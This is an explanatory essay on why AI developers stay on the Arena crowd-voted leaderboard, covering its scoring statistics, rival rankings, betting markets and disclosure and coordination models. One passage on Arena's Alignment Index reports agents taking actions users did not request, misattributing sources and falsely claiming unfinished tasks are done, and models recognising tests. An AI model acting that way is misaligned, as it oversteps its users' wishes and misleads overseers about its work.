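# Why AI developers cannot walk away from a dominant public leaderboard

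## How a crowd-voted leaderboard ranks AI models

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their results on a common test. Most of the models listed are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer written requests with text. Hundreds of them exist, and a buyer or journalist who cannot try them all may look at a ranking instead. One ranking, Arena, has had unusual influence on such people. Visitors to its website ask two unnamed models any question they like and vote for the better answer, and Arena calculates each model's score from millions of these votes rather than from a set exam. A developer, meaning a company or laboratory that builds models, may distrust the ranking and still find it hard to leave. How far the distrust is justified depends first on what the score measures and how precisely it can distinguish between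 models.

Arena started in 2023 at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit led by researchers at the developer Cohere, traces it to LMSYS, a collaboration between Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI. The project later moved to its own website as LMArena, became a company in 2025 and took its present name in 2026. The company sells evaluations to developers and other businesses. By January 2024, the project had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, put the total above 3.5 million in September 2025, and on 22 November 2026 Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its text ranking alone.

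### From a prompt to a vote

Arena calls each comparison a battle. The site supplies no questions, so a visitor types her own request, such as one for help with a cover letter. The site draws two models, sends the request to both, and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. If she is undecided after the first replies, she can continue the conversation with both. She then votes for one of the models, declares a tie, or rejects both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after she votes, and it draws a new pair for her next vote.

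According to the founders' own paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), they asked people to compare two answers rather than grade each one because a crowd of strangers shares no grading scheme, but each person can say which answer they prefer. The founders also filtered out conversations that mention a model or its maker by name. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena's *FAQ* says those votes do not count towards the ranking.

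### From votes to a score

A plain tally of wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena at first dealt with this as chess does, through the Elo system, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. In December 2023 it switched to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that takes all the votes together. The method gives each model i a positive number π_i, its strength, and sets the chance that i beats j at

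P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A model of strength 3 thus beats a model of strength 1 in three battles out of four. Nobody knows the strengths in advance, so a computer searches for the set that makes the actual votes most probable. Two models that never met can still be ranked relative to each other through the opponents that link them. The formula has no outcome for a tie, but Chiang and colleagues record each vote as a number from 0 to 1, so a tie can count as half a win for each side. They also give less weight to votes on pairs that the site shows often, so that these pairs do not dominate the result.

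Only the ratios between strengths have any meaning, since doubling every π leaves each probability as it was. For the published table Arena converts the strengths to a scale like the one in chess. If p is the probability that one model beats another, the gap between their Arena scores is

score gap = 400 · log10(p / (1 − p))

The odds of a win, p/(1 − p), equal π_i/π_j. Even odds give a score gap of zero, a 64% chance of winning gives a gap of 100 points, and odds of ten to one give 400. A score of 1500 is meaningful only relative to other scores, because the gap between two scores is what converts to a win rate.

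The gaps between top models are small. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, report that in March 2026 the first-ranked model beat the twentieth 58% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points (400 × log₁₀(0.58/0.42)). In 42 of every 100 battles with a winner, a visitor would have preferred the twentieth-ranked model's answer.

### How close the top is

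A score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and a different set of visitors would have produced a slightly different one, so Arena prints a margin beside each score. A score of 1507 ±5 means an interval from 1502 to 1512. LMArena's public ranking code computes 95% intervals, which means that if the same voting were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true value. More votes make the interval narrower. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had 5,842 votes and a margin of ±8, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had about four times as many votes and a margin of ±5.

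The table below compares Arena's rankings from early September and late November. The September figures come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The November scores also come from IT之家 and match those on Arena's own page. Anthropic makes the Claude models, Google makes Gemini and Meta makes Muse. The words in brackets are settings for how much computing a model uses to answer.

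| Place | 31 August–6 September 2026 | Score | 23–29 November 2026 | Score | Votes (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ±5 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1505 ±4 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1504 ±11 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1502 ±4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 |
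| 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 1499 ±10 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1498 ±3 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1494 ±4 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1494 ±9 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 |
| 9 | Claude Opus 5 (High) | 1493 ±5 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ±5 | 22,920 |
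| 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1492 ±5 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 |

In September, the leader was two points ahead of second place, which gave it an expected win rate of 50.3%. The top ten models were within 15 points of each other, so the leader's expected win rate over the tenth was about 52%. By November, Google's new models had widened the gaps slightly. The leader was 7 points ahead of second place and 26 ahead of tenth, for expected win rates of 51% and 54%. Scores further down were still close. The seventeenth model had 1490 points and the twenty-second had 1488, so the leader's expected win rate over the twentieth was between 55% and 56%, down from 58% in March.

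For such near-ties, Arena publishes a rank spread beside each place, which is the range of places that the margins allow. A model's best possible place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above its lower end. By this rule, six of the top ten models in September could be first, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, which stood eighth. In November four could, including Muse Wonder, which qualified by a single point. The table still shows one model in first place because Arena orders models by score alone and gives no two of them the same rank.

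### What the method assumes

The margins of error account for random variation in a limited number of votes. Chiang and colleagues compute them with a method that remains valid in large samples even when real win rates depart from the Bradley–Terry formula. The margins do not account for flaws in how the votes were gathered, and Singh and colleagues list conditions that the voting must meet for the ranking method to work.

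Sampling has to be unbiased, so that the battles behind a score fairly represent the model. Private testing breaks this condition if a developer can try several unreleased versions and publish only the best score, because that score is partly luck. Uneven vote counts are a milder problem. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers there compared several rating systems and found Bradley–Terry rankings accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons; otherwise a newcomer could look stronger than it was. The November leader had 4,255 votes and the model in seventh place had 84,109. Arena's ranking code contains a reweighting step for models with few battles, and the leader's wide margin of error shows that its score is provisional.

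Conditions also have to stay the same, because the method infers results from shared opponents. If A beats B and B beats C, the method predicts that A would beat C, but this is only reliable if all three faced the same kind of task. Arena's tasks have changed. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. They also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, so those models' scores are based on older prompts. To test the possible effect, they simulated 2,000 battles among four models, with one type of task gradually replacing another. Withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final position of all four.

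The voters might change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this on 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions had stayed fixed. Voters became harsher: in fourteen pairs that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024, when the data are densest, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. This is reassuring for Arena because the ranking depends mainly on who wins, and it leaves changes in prompts and in the set of models as the remaining concern. Elo would handle those changes differently because it updates ratings after each vote. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that such ratings adapt when conditions shift but never settle, while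 a rating fitted to all votes at once settles on the true value, if there is one, but does not adapt.

Finally, the battles have to form a connected web. For any division of the models into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Otherwise the votes put no limit on the gap in strength between the groups, and the calculation has no definite answer. Singh and colleagues simulated seven models with known strengths. The calculation recovered the correct order from 2,000 battles in a dense web, but misplaced four models when the same number of battles formed a sparse one. This is evidence of a risk, but they did not show that Arena's own battles were disconnected.

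### Why researchers welcomed it

Arena appeared when the usual tests were losing their value. Those tests were static, with a fixed list of questions and known answers, often multiple choice. They were cheap and anyone could repeat them, but once the questions are public, they can end up in the text developers use to train new models, and a high score may then reflect memory. They also fit poorly with much of what people ask of a chatbot, such as writing a cover letter, which has no single correct answer.

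Arena's visitors brought new questions every day, in more than 100 languages, and decided for themselves what counted as a good answer. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts by subject and found 600 clusters, from poetry to medical queries. The largest held only 1% of the prompts. To check the votes, they had Berkeley graduate students judge a random sample of battles between GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, and two weaker models. The students did not see the models' names and could use a search engine to check facts. Visitors and students agreed in 73% to 83% of cases, while two students judging the same battles agreed in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to visitors who overlooked factual errors. The result supports the votes as a measure of preference, but GPT-4 Turbo won more than three quarters of the time, and agreement could well be lower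 for models as closely matched as the present leaders.

The measured gap between two models also depends on what people ask. In a side experiment with an AI judge, GPT-4 beat the open model Llama 2 70B on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python but only 53% of requests for film recommendations. A crowd with different interests could therefore change the gap between the same two models. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest releases, and they acknowledged that the votes measured helpfulness but not safety.

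## What makes one leaderboard dominant

The pressure on developers to stay on Arena comes from outsiders who act on the narrow gaps at the top of its ranking, or who developers believe will. A developer could ignore those gaps if nobody else acted on them.

### What dominance means

A venue is an organisation that runs a public ranking of models. It has influence if a developer gains more from outsiders, in sales, funding or coverage, when its model ranks first than when a model of the same quality ranks tenth. It is dominant if that gap stays large even though outsiders can also consult other rankings. This definition doesn't depend on what the developer thinks of the ranking method. Dominance comes in degrees, and a venue can have it among people choosing a chatbot but have little among companies choosing a coding tool.

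A leaderboard can be popular without being dominant. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, puts Arena's monthly active users above 5 million in 2025, up from 800,000 a year earlier, but those people may just want free chatbots. Developers could ignore Arena's rankings if no buyer or reporter read them, however many people voted. They would find it harder to ignore an obscure ranking that a few large purchasing departments followed.

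A ranking can be dominant without being accurate. Outsiders rely on scores because they cannot easily judge the product themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) calls model quality a credence good, the economists' term for something whose quality buyers have to take largely on trust. Chat is a partial exception, since anyone can try two chatbots in an afternoon, though not hundreds. The paper simulates a market of six developers and 51 groups of customers, in which published scores influence which developer a group adopts, while the model's true abilities determine how satisfied the group is afterwards. A benchmark can therefore steer customers towards a model that serves them worse than its score suggested. Because the researchers built that separation into the rules, the simulation illustrates how a dominant benchmark can be inaccurate, but not how often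 this happens.

### How the position builds

On its home page, Arena invites visitors to sign up for free access to "the world's top AI models". Sacra describes this as an exchange of free use for human evaluations. A large, varied crowd of voters makes the ranking harder to dismiss. A credible ranking gives developers a reason to enter their models, and the new models give visitors a reason to come back. Economists call this a two-sided network effect, because each group makes the site more valuable to the other.

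New models are added to Arena steadily. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records additions on each day from 6 to 10 October. Mistral Large 4, a new model from the French developer Mistral, entered the web-development ranking on the 7th and the text and agent rankings on the 8th. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) lists further additions in November, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

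A rival that relies on votes has to start this loop from nothing. It needs leading models to attract visitors, and it needs visitors to interest the developers of those models. Its scores would also be less informative at first because it would have few models to compare. The growth in users fits this account but does not prove it, since interest in chatbots was rising everywhere in those years.

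Votes take time to collect. In summer 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which automatically estimates a new model's score while the votes come in. This lets Arena publish an estimate about as early as leaderboards that don't rely on votes.

### Citing what others cite

Once a ranking is well known, people may cite it without examining it. In game theory, a focal point is an option that people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. A reporter who needs one line on which company is ahead can use Arena's table and expect readers and editors to accept it. Sherwood News' *AI leaderboard maker LMArena hits $1.7 billion valuation* told readers who want to know who is up and who is down to "look no further". Constantin (2026) wrote in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab used it. Such sentences are evidence of the ranking's standing with the press, and they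 add to it whether or not the reporter has checked the method.

News stories sometimes report bets on a leaderboard without mentioning the leaderboard. In October 2026 the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 published *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, which covered bets on which company would have that month's "best AI model". The odds were 70% for Google, 23% for Anthropic and below 1% for OpenAI. The article presented them as the market's judgement of each company's strength in AI development, without mentioning that the bets would pay out according to Arena's text table. In December 2025, The Deep View's newsletter item *Prediction markets* presented the same kind of odds as a forecast of who would lead the AI race, next to odds on which company would have the largest market value. Bettors then gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March and 65% for the end of June, but Anthropic's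 models led on both dates.

### Evidence that rank matters elsewhere

Betting is the best-measured use of Arena's ranking. Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where people trade contracts on future events. A winning contract pays one dollar and a losing one pays nothing, so traders read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. *TOPMODEL*, the legal terms for Kalshi's contract on the ranking, specifies Arena's leaderboard, under its old name, as the source of the result. The retail broker Robinhood offered a weekly version, *Best AI this week*, in July 2026.

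The table below gives the rules for the December 2026 contracts and the sums traded in earlier months, from DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). Both exchanges use the text ranking without style control, a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers.

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| What a contract backs | One model | One company |
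| Time of the check on 31 December | 10 a.m. US Eastern | Noon US Eastern |
| Column that decides | Rank (UB), the best place the margins allow | Rank |
| Tiebreakers, in order | Arena score, number of votes, earlier release | Arena score including decimals, company name in alphabetical order |
| Volume, August 2025 to October 2026 | About $12 million | About $202 million |

The exchanges count volume differently, so the last row gives only a rough comparison. Polymarket also excludes models that have only an AutoEval score. Several models can tie for first place under Kalshi's column, in which case the one with the highest Arena score wins. A one-point lead, well inside the margin of error, therefore pays as much as a fifty-point lead.

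Traders accept Arena's table for settling bets, but they don't necessarily trust it as a measure of quality. An exchange needs a public figure that anyone can check at a fixed hour, and Arena supplies one. Polymarket's monthly volume has fallen from a peak of $36.3 million in December 2025 to about $4.2 million in both September and October 2026. Long winning runs may have made the bets dull, though traders still put $22.3 million into the June market, when Anthropic had already won four months in a row.

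For the other audiences, the sources offer much more assertion than measurement. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* credits Arena with influence on "funding, launches, and PR cycles" but gives no figures. Hays and colleagues write that consumers, investors and technology companies treat such rankings as credible and economically relevant, but they cite only one reference for each group. The reference for technology companies is a post from the cloud business of Alibaba, a Chinese developer. In a simulation by Dave and colleagues, capital flows towards developers with high scores, but this is a rule of the simulation rather than a finding about real investors. The venture funds that bought shares in Arena evidently expect demand for evaluation, but that doesn't show that they use the leaderboard to choose which developers to back.

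Accounts of how companies choose AI models differ. The finance site HedgeCo.Net describes companies looking for benchmarks to help them choose among competing models in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). IT之家 reports in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that businesses are no longer satisfied with standard test scores and want to know which model suits their own work. A buyer could use a public ranking to draw up a shortlist, then run private trials to make the choice. In that case, the ranking would matter most to developers too little known to be shortlisted without it.

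In principle, one could measure the effect of rank by comparing the sales or press coverage of developers in first place with those just behind. Their models are nearly equal, so any consistent difference would come from rank itself. The published accounts include no such comparison, but developers' behavior can be observed. Hays and colleagues point out that developers regularly enter models with no chance of coming first. In August 2025 OpenAI released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and later entered them on Arena although they were clearly weaker than its main products.

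To explain this, Hays and colleagues assume that a developer values first place in many smaller rankings, such as the one among open-weight models or among cheap ones. Each ranking L has a weight ν(L) between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The developer's benefit is then

u = sum of ν(L) over every ranking L in which one of its models is first

OpenAI's entry makes sense if the formula gives some weight to first place among open-weight models. Hays and colleagues assumed that the formula describes developers' motives, and they did not estimate its weights from data.

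### The rival rankings of 2026

Arena is now one of several rankings that people cite. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines the results of many tests into its Intelligence Index. The company runs the same English prompts through every model, so it doesn't need a crowd of voters and can rank a model soon after release. The research group Epoch AI also merges many benchmarks into one scale, which is useful for following progress over the years. OpenRouter, a service that routes programmers' requests to many developers' models, ranks models by how much text they process for its customers. This measures what people use, although a low price or one very busy application can raise a model's rank.

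These venues often disagree with Arena about which model is ahead. DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 reached the top of Artificial Analysis's index in mid-April 2026. Yet Kalshi's contracts on Arena's table paid out on the older Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of April, May and June. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, Artificial Analysis placed it third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. That month, Fable 5.2 ranked eighth in Arena's text ranking, and no OpenAI model was in the top ten.

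OpenAI did better on LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly rewrites its questions to prevent memorisation. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported in late August that OpenAI held four of the top six places in LiveBench's coding ranking. Kalshi runs a contract on that ranking too, so betting exchanges do not rely on Arena alone.

Building a new leaderboard is still technically hard. *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) argues that developers have a clear, if expensive, method for raising scores, while nobody has an equally clear method for building meaningful tests of the most advanced models. That difficulty protects established leaderboards, including Artificial Analysis.

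### Arena's move into agents and alignment

Arena has expanded beyond chat, and by late 2026 it offered fourteen leaderboards, including ones for video, documents and web search. Its method changed most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, such as writing and testing a program. Because two long pieces of work are harder to compare than two replies, Agent Arena replaces pairwise votes with what the company calls causal tracing. This method treats an agent as a system of several components and draws on millions of interactions with people using agents on the site for their jobs. Arena has since added task categories and the cost of completing tasks, on the grounds that a single performance ranking was no longer enough.

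On 8 October 2026 Arena added the Alignment Index, which ranks models by how reliably they behave as agents. It covers three failures in real sessions: taking actions the user did not ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished an unfinished task, which Arena calls "deceptive completion". The company argues that fixed tests fail once a model recognises that it is being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in actual use. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

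The index covers less than its name suggests. HedgeCo.Net describes its purpose as measuring how AI can deviate from human values, but a model could avoid all three failures it measures and still help a user do something dangerous. Arena also can't simply rely on the authority of its crowd, because visitors don't pick the winner and the results depend heavily on how the company identifies a failure. After two months, there is little sign of how buyers or regulators will treat the results. If they come to rely on them, developers will have a commercial reason to reduce those three failures in particular.

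### How far Arena still dominates

On this evidence, Arena remains dominant only in ranking chat answers by human preference. None of the rivals described here measures the same thing on a similar scale, and the main bets on the "best" AI model still depend on Arena's text table. For general ability and coding, it is one of several recognised leaderboards. A developer that ranks poorly on Arena can point to Artificial Analysis or LiveBench instead, and reporters will recognise the names.

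Suppose the weights in the formula from Hays and colleagues apply to whole venues as well as to the rankings inside one, and that Arena has a weight of 0.7 while three rivals have 0.1 each. A developer that could come first on Arena would give up most of its possible benefit by leaving. If all four venues had weights of 0.25, it could leave any one and keep three quarters. The difficulty of leaving therefore depends on how concentrated outsiders' attention is, and a venue that used no votes could be just as hard to leave. It might be harder, because Artificial Analysis, for example, can test any model on sale to the public, whether or not the developer wants to take part.

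## Why leaving alone costs a developer more than staying

Arena can list a model without its developer's agreement, so long as the public can already use the model. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its listing policy as of October 2026, a model qualifies if its developer has released the weights, sells access through a public API, or offers a public service such as ChatGPT. Once testing of a public model begins, Arena does not pause or stop it, and it publishes the score at the end. Under the policy that LMSYS (2024) published in the leaderboard's first year, a developer could ask for one day's notice before a listing but could not veto it.

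### How far a developer can leave

A developer that wants less to do with Arena can take several steps, and the more drastic ones depend partly on Arena.

| Step | What the developer does | What remains out of its control |
|---|---|---|
| Stop advertising a rank | Leaves Arena scores out of its announcements | Anyone can still look up the rank |
| Stop private testing | Sends Arena no unreleased models | Arena can list the models after release |
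| Stop supplying access | Closes its API to Arena | Others can run any model whose weights are public |
| Refuse a listing | Asks Arena to drop its models | Arena can say no |

The first two steps are easy because private testing is optional and a developer can withdraw an unreleased model before the test ends. The developer then goes without the private score and the visitors' conversations, which Arena shares with developers to help them improve their models.

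Cutting off Arena's access to a model is harder. Arena removes a model if its API closes within 30 days of launch, but a developer that closed its API to everyone would also lose its customers. As the policy is worded, a model whose API closes after those 30 days could keep its score. The policy has no rule for a developer that blocks only Arena. The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off access at all, because anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

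A developer could also release a model so narrowly that it never qualifies for the leaderboard. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, admitted any model with an API that had clear prices and documentation. By October the policy also required the API to be global and generally accessible. A model sold in only a few countries would no longer qualify, but few developers would give up that many customers to avoid a ranking.

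Even after agreeing to remove a participant, a ranking's publisher can list it again. Moos (2026), in *Maximizing Ranking Performance May Be A Losing Strategy For Business Schools*, gives the example of the French chef Sébastien Bras, who in 2017 persuaded the Michelin guide to withdraw his restaurant's three stars. A year later Michelin listed the restaurant again, with two stars, without asking him.

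A developer with a public model therefore can't leave completely unless Arena cooperates. The usual argument that leaving hurts a developer assumes that its model disappears from the leaderboard. If the model stays listed against the developer's wishes, the developer loses less by leaving but also achieves less.

### The argument and its weak points

The case that a developer cannot afford to leave alone rests on five premises.

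1. Outsiders rely on the ranking.
2. They cannot easily judge a model's quality themselves.
3. While rivals appear in the ranking, outsiders take a developer's absence as bad news.
4. A developer that leaves gives up feedback that its rivals keep.
5. No developer can bind the others to leave with it.

If all five hold, a lone leaver loses customers and information while the ranking keeps its influence. Each of them is open to objection.

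Outside the betting exchanges, there is little data on how much people rely on Arena, and some testimony suggests that their reliance is limited. Goedecke, in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop*, observes that for at least a year the public's view of which models were strongest had differed from Arena's ranking. He gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet line, which was reputed to be the best in its class. If a developer can earn that reputation without a matching rank, its customers are getting their information elsewhere. But Goedecke also says that people still take the leaderboard seriously. And Sonnet was on Arena throughout, so its success helps us judge how much a mediocre rank harms a developer, but not how much having no rank would.

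The claim that buyers cannot judge models for themselves is true of small differences but much weaker for large ones. Suppose a company wants to know which of two models its staff prefer. If one would win 58% of the time, as the first-ranked model did against the twentieth in March, the company needs about 300 side-by-side comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. If one would win 75% of the time on the company's own tasks, about 30 are enough. A buyer can therefore find the differences that matter to her, and she loses little by missing the rest. This objection is strongest for companies with a definite task and a shortlist, which journalists and investors usually lack.

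### How outsiders read an absence

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 why staying silent can hurt a seller. Suppose that developers' qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own quality and can prove it for free by appearing in a trusted ranking, and buyers know this. If no developer appeared, buyers would assume that each had the average quality, 50. Every developer above 50 would then do better to appear. Buyers would realise that only the lower half had stayed silent, and would lower their estimate of a silent developer to 25. That would give developers between 25 and 50 a reason to appear, which would lower the estimate to 12.5, and so on. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends with every developer above 0 in the ranking and buyers assuming the worst of any developer that stays out.

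Appearing isn't free for a developer that objects to the ranking, so suppose that taking part costs it the equivalent of 5 points of quality. If everyone below some quality t stays out, buyers value the absent developers at their average, t/2. A developer exactly at t must be indifferent between the two choices, so

t − 5 = t/2, which gives t = 10

Developers of quality below 10 stay off the leaderboard, and buyers value them at 5. Buyers would also value a developer of quality 90 at 5 if it stayed off on principle, since they cannot see why it stayed out.

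Real people are more trusting than this. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, ran a laboratory game in which a sender had private information and could reveal it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback on their earlier judgements. Senders seem to have understood this, since how much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average they were right.

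Trusting buyers benefit weak developers more than strong ones. Suppose buyers always value an absent developer at 40. Every developer above 40 then appears on the leaderboard, and the absent ones have a true average of 20, so buyers overrate them by an average of 20 points. A developer of quality 90 still loses 50 points if it stays away. Reporters who follow rankings every week may also learn to be more suspicious of absence than players in a short experiment.

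A more serious objection is that buyers usually know something else about the developer. Luca and Smith (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure*, checked the websites of 240 American business schools for mentions of their rankings. The best schools were the least likely to mention theirs, though they should have been the keenest if silence always looked bad. Schools that *U.S. News & World Report* ranked from 26th to 50th were 66 percentage points more likely than the top ten to mention a rank from one of the five main publishers. Schools that appeared often in the *New York Times* were also less likely to mention one. Luca and Smith connect this with countersignalling, in which a strong party keeps quiet to show confidence that other information will favour it. But the top schools were still in the rankings, where any applicant could look them up. The finding suggests that a famous developer could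 stop advertising its Arena rank with little harm, but it doesn't show that the developer could safely disappear from the table.

*In The Rankings Game, B-Schools Can 'Lose by Gaining'* (Ethier, 2026) reports a study by Moos of how absence from rankings relates to applicants' interest in MBA programmes. Moos examined 144 yearly records of programmes at 64 schools between 2014 and 2018, and measured interest by the number of admission test scores that applicants sent to each programme. He then looked for combinations of results, across seven programme rankings, three accreditations and three university rankings, that went with high or low interest. Five combinations went with more interest, and in some of them the programme was missing from as many as three major rankings. For example, the business schools of University College Dublin and the University of Hong Kong were missing from *Businessweek*,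 *Forbes* and *U.S. News* but did well in the *Financial Times* and *The Economist*. The combination that went with less interest was absence from every programme ranking, even when the school had accreditation or its university ranked highly.

Some of these schools were absent only because they were ineligible. *U.S. News* ranks only American business schools, so no informed applicant would have held Dublin's absence against it, whereas a developer that left Arena would have made a visible choice. The study also shows only which combinations occurred together with interest, so a school that withdrew from a ranking might not get the same result. Still, it gives good reason to qualify the premise. Absence from one ranking does little harm when similar rankings support the same product's reputation, and more when none do. On that reading, a maker of coding tools could leave Arena more safely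 than a maker of general chatbots. Moos makes the same distinction, arguing that institutions with many rankings can choose among them but that a single dominant table "chooses for them".

### What a leaver loses, and whom it can take along

A developer that gives up private testing loses scores and conversations that its rivals still receive. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The value of these data is disputed, and the largest developers need them least, since they can run comparisons with their own chatbots' users. A developer that leaves might also keep some of the data, because visitors' prompts pass through a developer's systems when Arena uses its API. Cohere supplied such prompts for the audit.

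Feedback is also odd evidence that a developer is trapped. If it helps the developer build better products, it is a good reason to stay. It is part of the trap only if the developer uses it mainly to climb a ranking that the developer would rather nobody followed.

Other groups have managed to withhold information collectively. Gottlieb and Smetters, economists at the Wharton School, describe students at many leading business schools who vote for policies of not disclosing their grades, though this makes their own records less informative. Coordination is harder for AI developers because they are competing companies in several countries, not students at one school who can hold a vote, and a joint boycott could interest competition authorities. But they may not need a binding agreement. If each would prefer to leave once most of the others had left, they would only need to believe each other's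 assurances that they will leave.

### A game with eleven developers

A small model shows how these pieces fit together. Eleven developers each decide whether to stay on Arena or leave. Staying costs each of them 3, which stands for the effort and distortion of competing in a ranking it distrusts. Being absent costs 10 times the share of its ten rivals that are still in the ranking, since outsiders have less reason to notice an absence as the table empties. The units are arbitrary. If k of a developer's rivals have left, its payoffs are

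staying: −3

leaving: −10 × (10 − k)/10 = −(10 − k)

Each developer gets −3 if everyone stays and −10 if it leaves alone. If they all left, each would get 0, the best result for all of them. But a developer that leaves when k of its ten rivals have left gets −(10 − k), which is better than the −3 from staying only if k is at least 8. If k is 7, leaving and staying give the same payoff.

This is a coordination problem. Both "everyone stays" and "everyone leaves" are stable, because a developer that changes course alone does worse in either case. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a joint exit would collapse because each developer would gain by going back.

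Now suppose that Arena also gives useful feedback, worth b to each developer that stays. The payoff from staying rises to b − 3.

| Rivals gone, out of ten | Leaving | Staying, b = 0 | Staying, b = 2 | Staying, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| 7 | −3 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| 8 | −2 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

At b = 2, a developer is indifferent between staying and leaving when nine rivals have left, so it leaves only after all ten have. Every developer would still prefer a joint exit, which gives each of them 0, to the present situation, which gives each −1. Once b is above 3, no developer wants to leave even if all the others have.

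The maximum cost of absence, here 10, stands for the venue's dominance. If we call it A, leaving is better when

A × (10 − k)/10 < 3 − b

With b = 0 and A = 7, six departures are enough. With A = 2.5, a developer that dislikes the ranking leaves without waiting for others. So the growth of rival rankings could let developers leave without any agreement among them.

### Trapped or satisfied

In this model, a developer is trapped if b is below 3, because it would prefer everyone to leave but will not leave alone. It is satisfied if b is above 3. Both kinds of developer stay on Arena and may advertise their rank, so they look the same from outside. The participation of every major developer is therefore no evidence that they are trapped.

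Telling them apart requires counting towards b only the benefits that would remain if nobody followed the ranking. A private test provides such a benefit if it helps a developer choose a model that people find more useful. If the test only helps the developer choose the variant that will rank highest, its benefit depends on the ranking's audience and belongs with the cost of absence.

In its 2025 reply to the audit, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena maintains that early feedback helps developers find their best models and that this benefits everyone. It adds that in the first months of 2025 it helped Cohere, whose researchers led the audit, evaluate nine unreleased models, two to three times as many as for developers like OpenAI and xAI.

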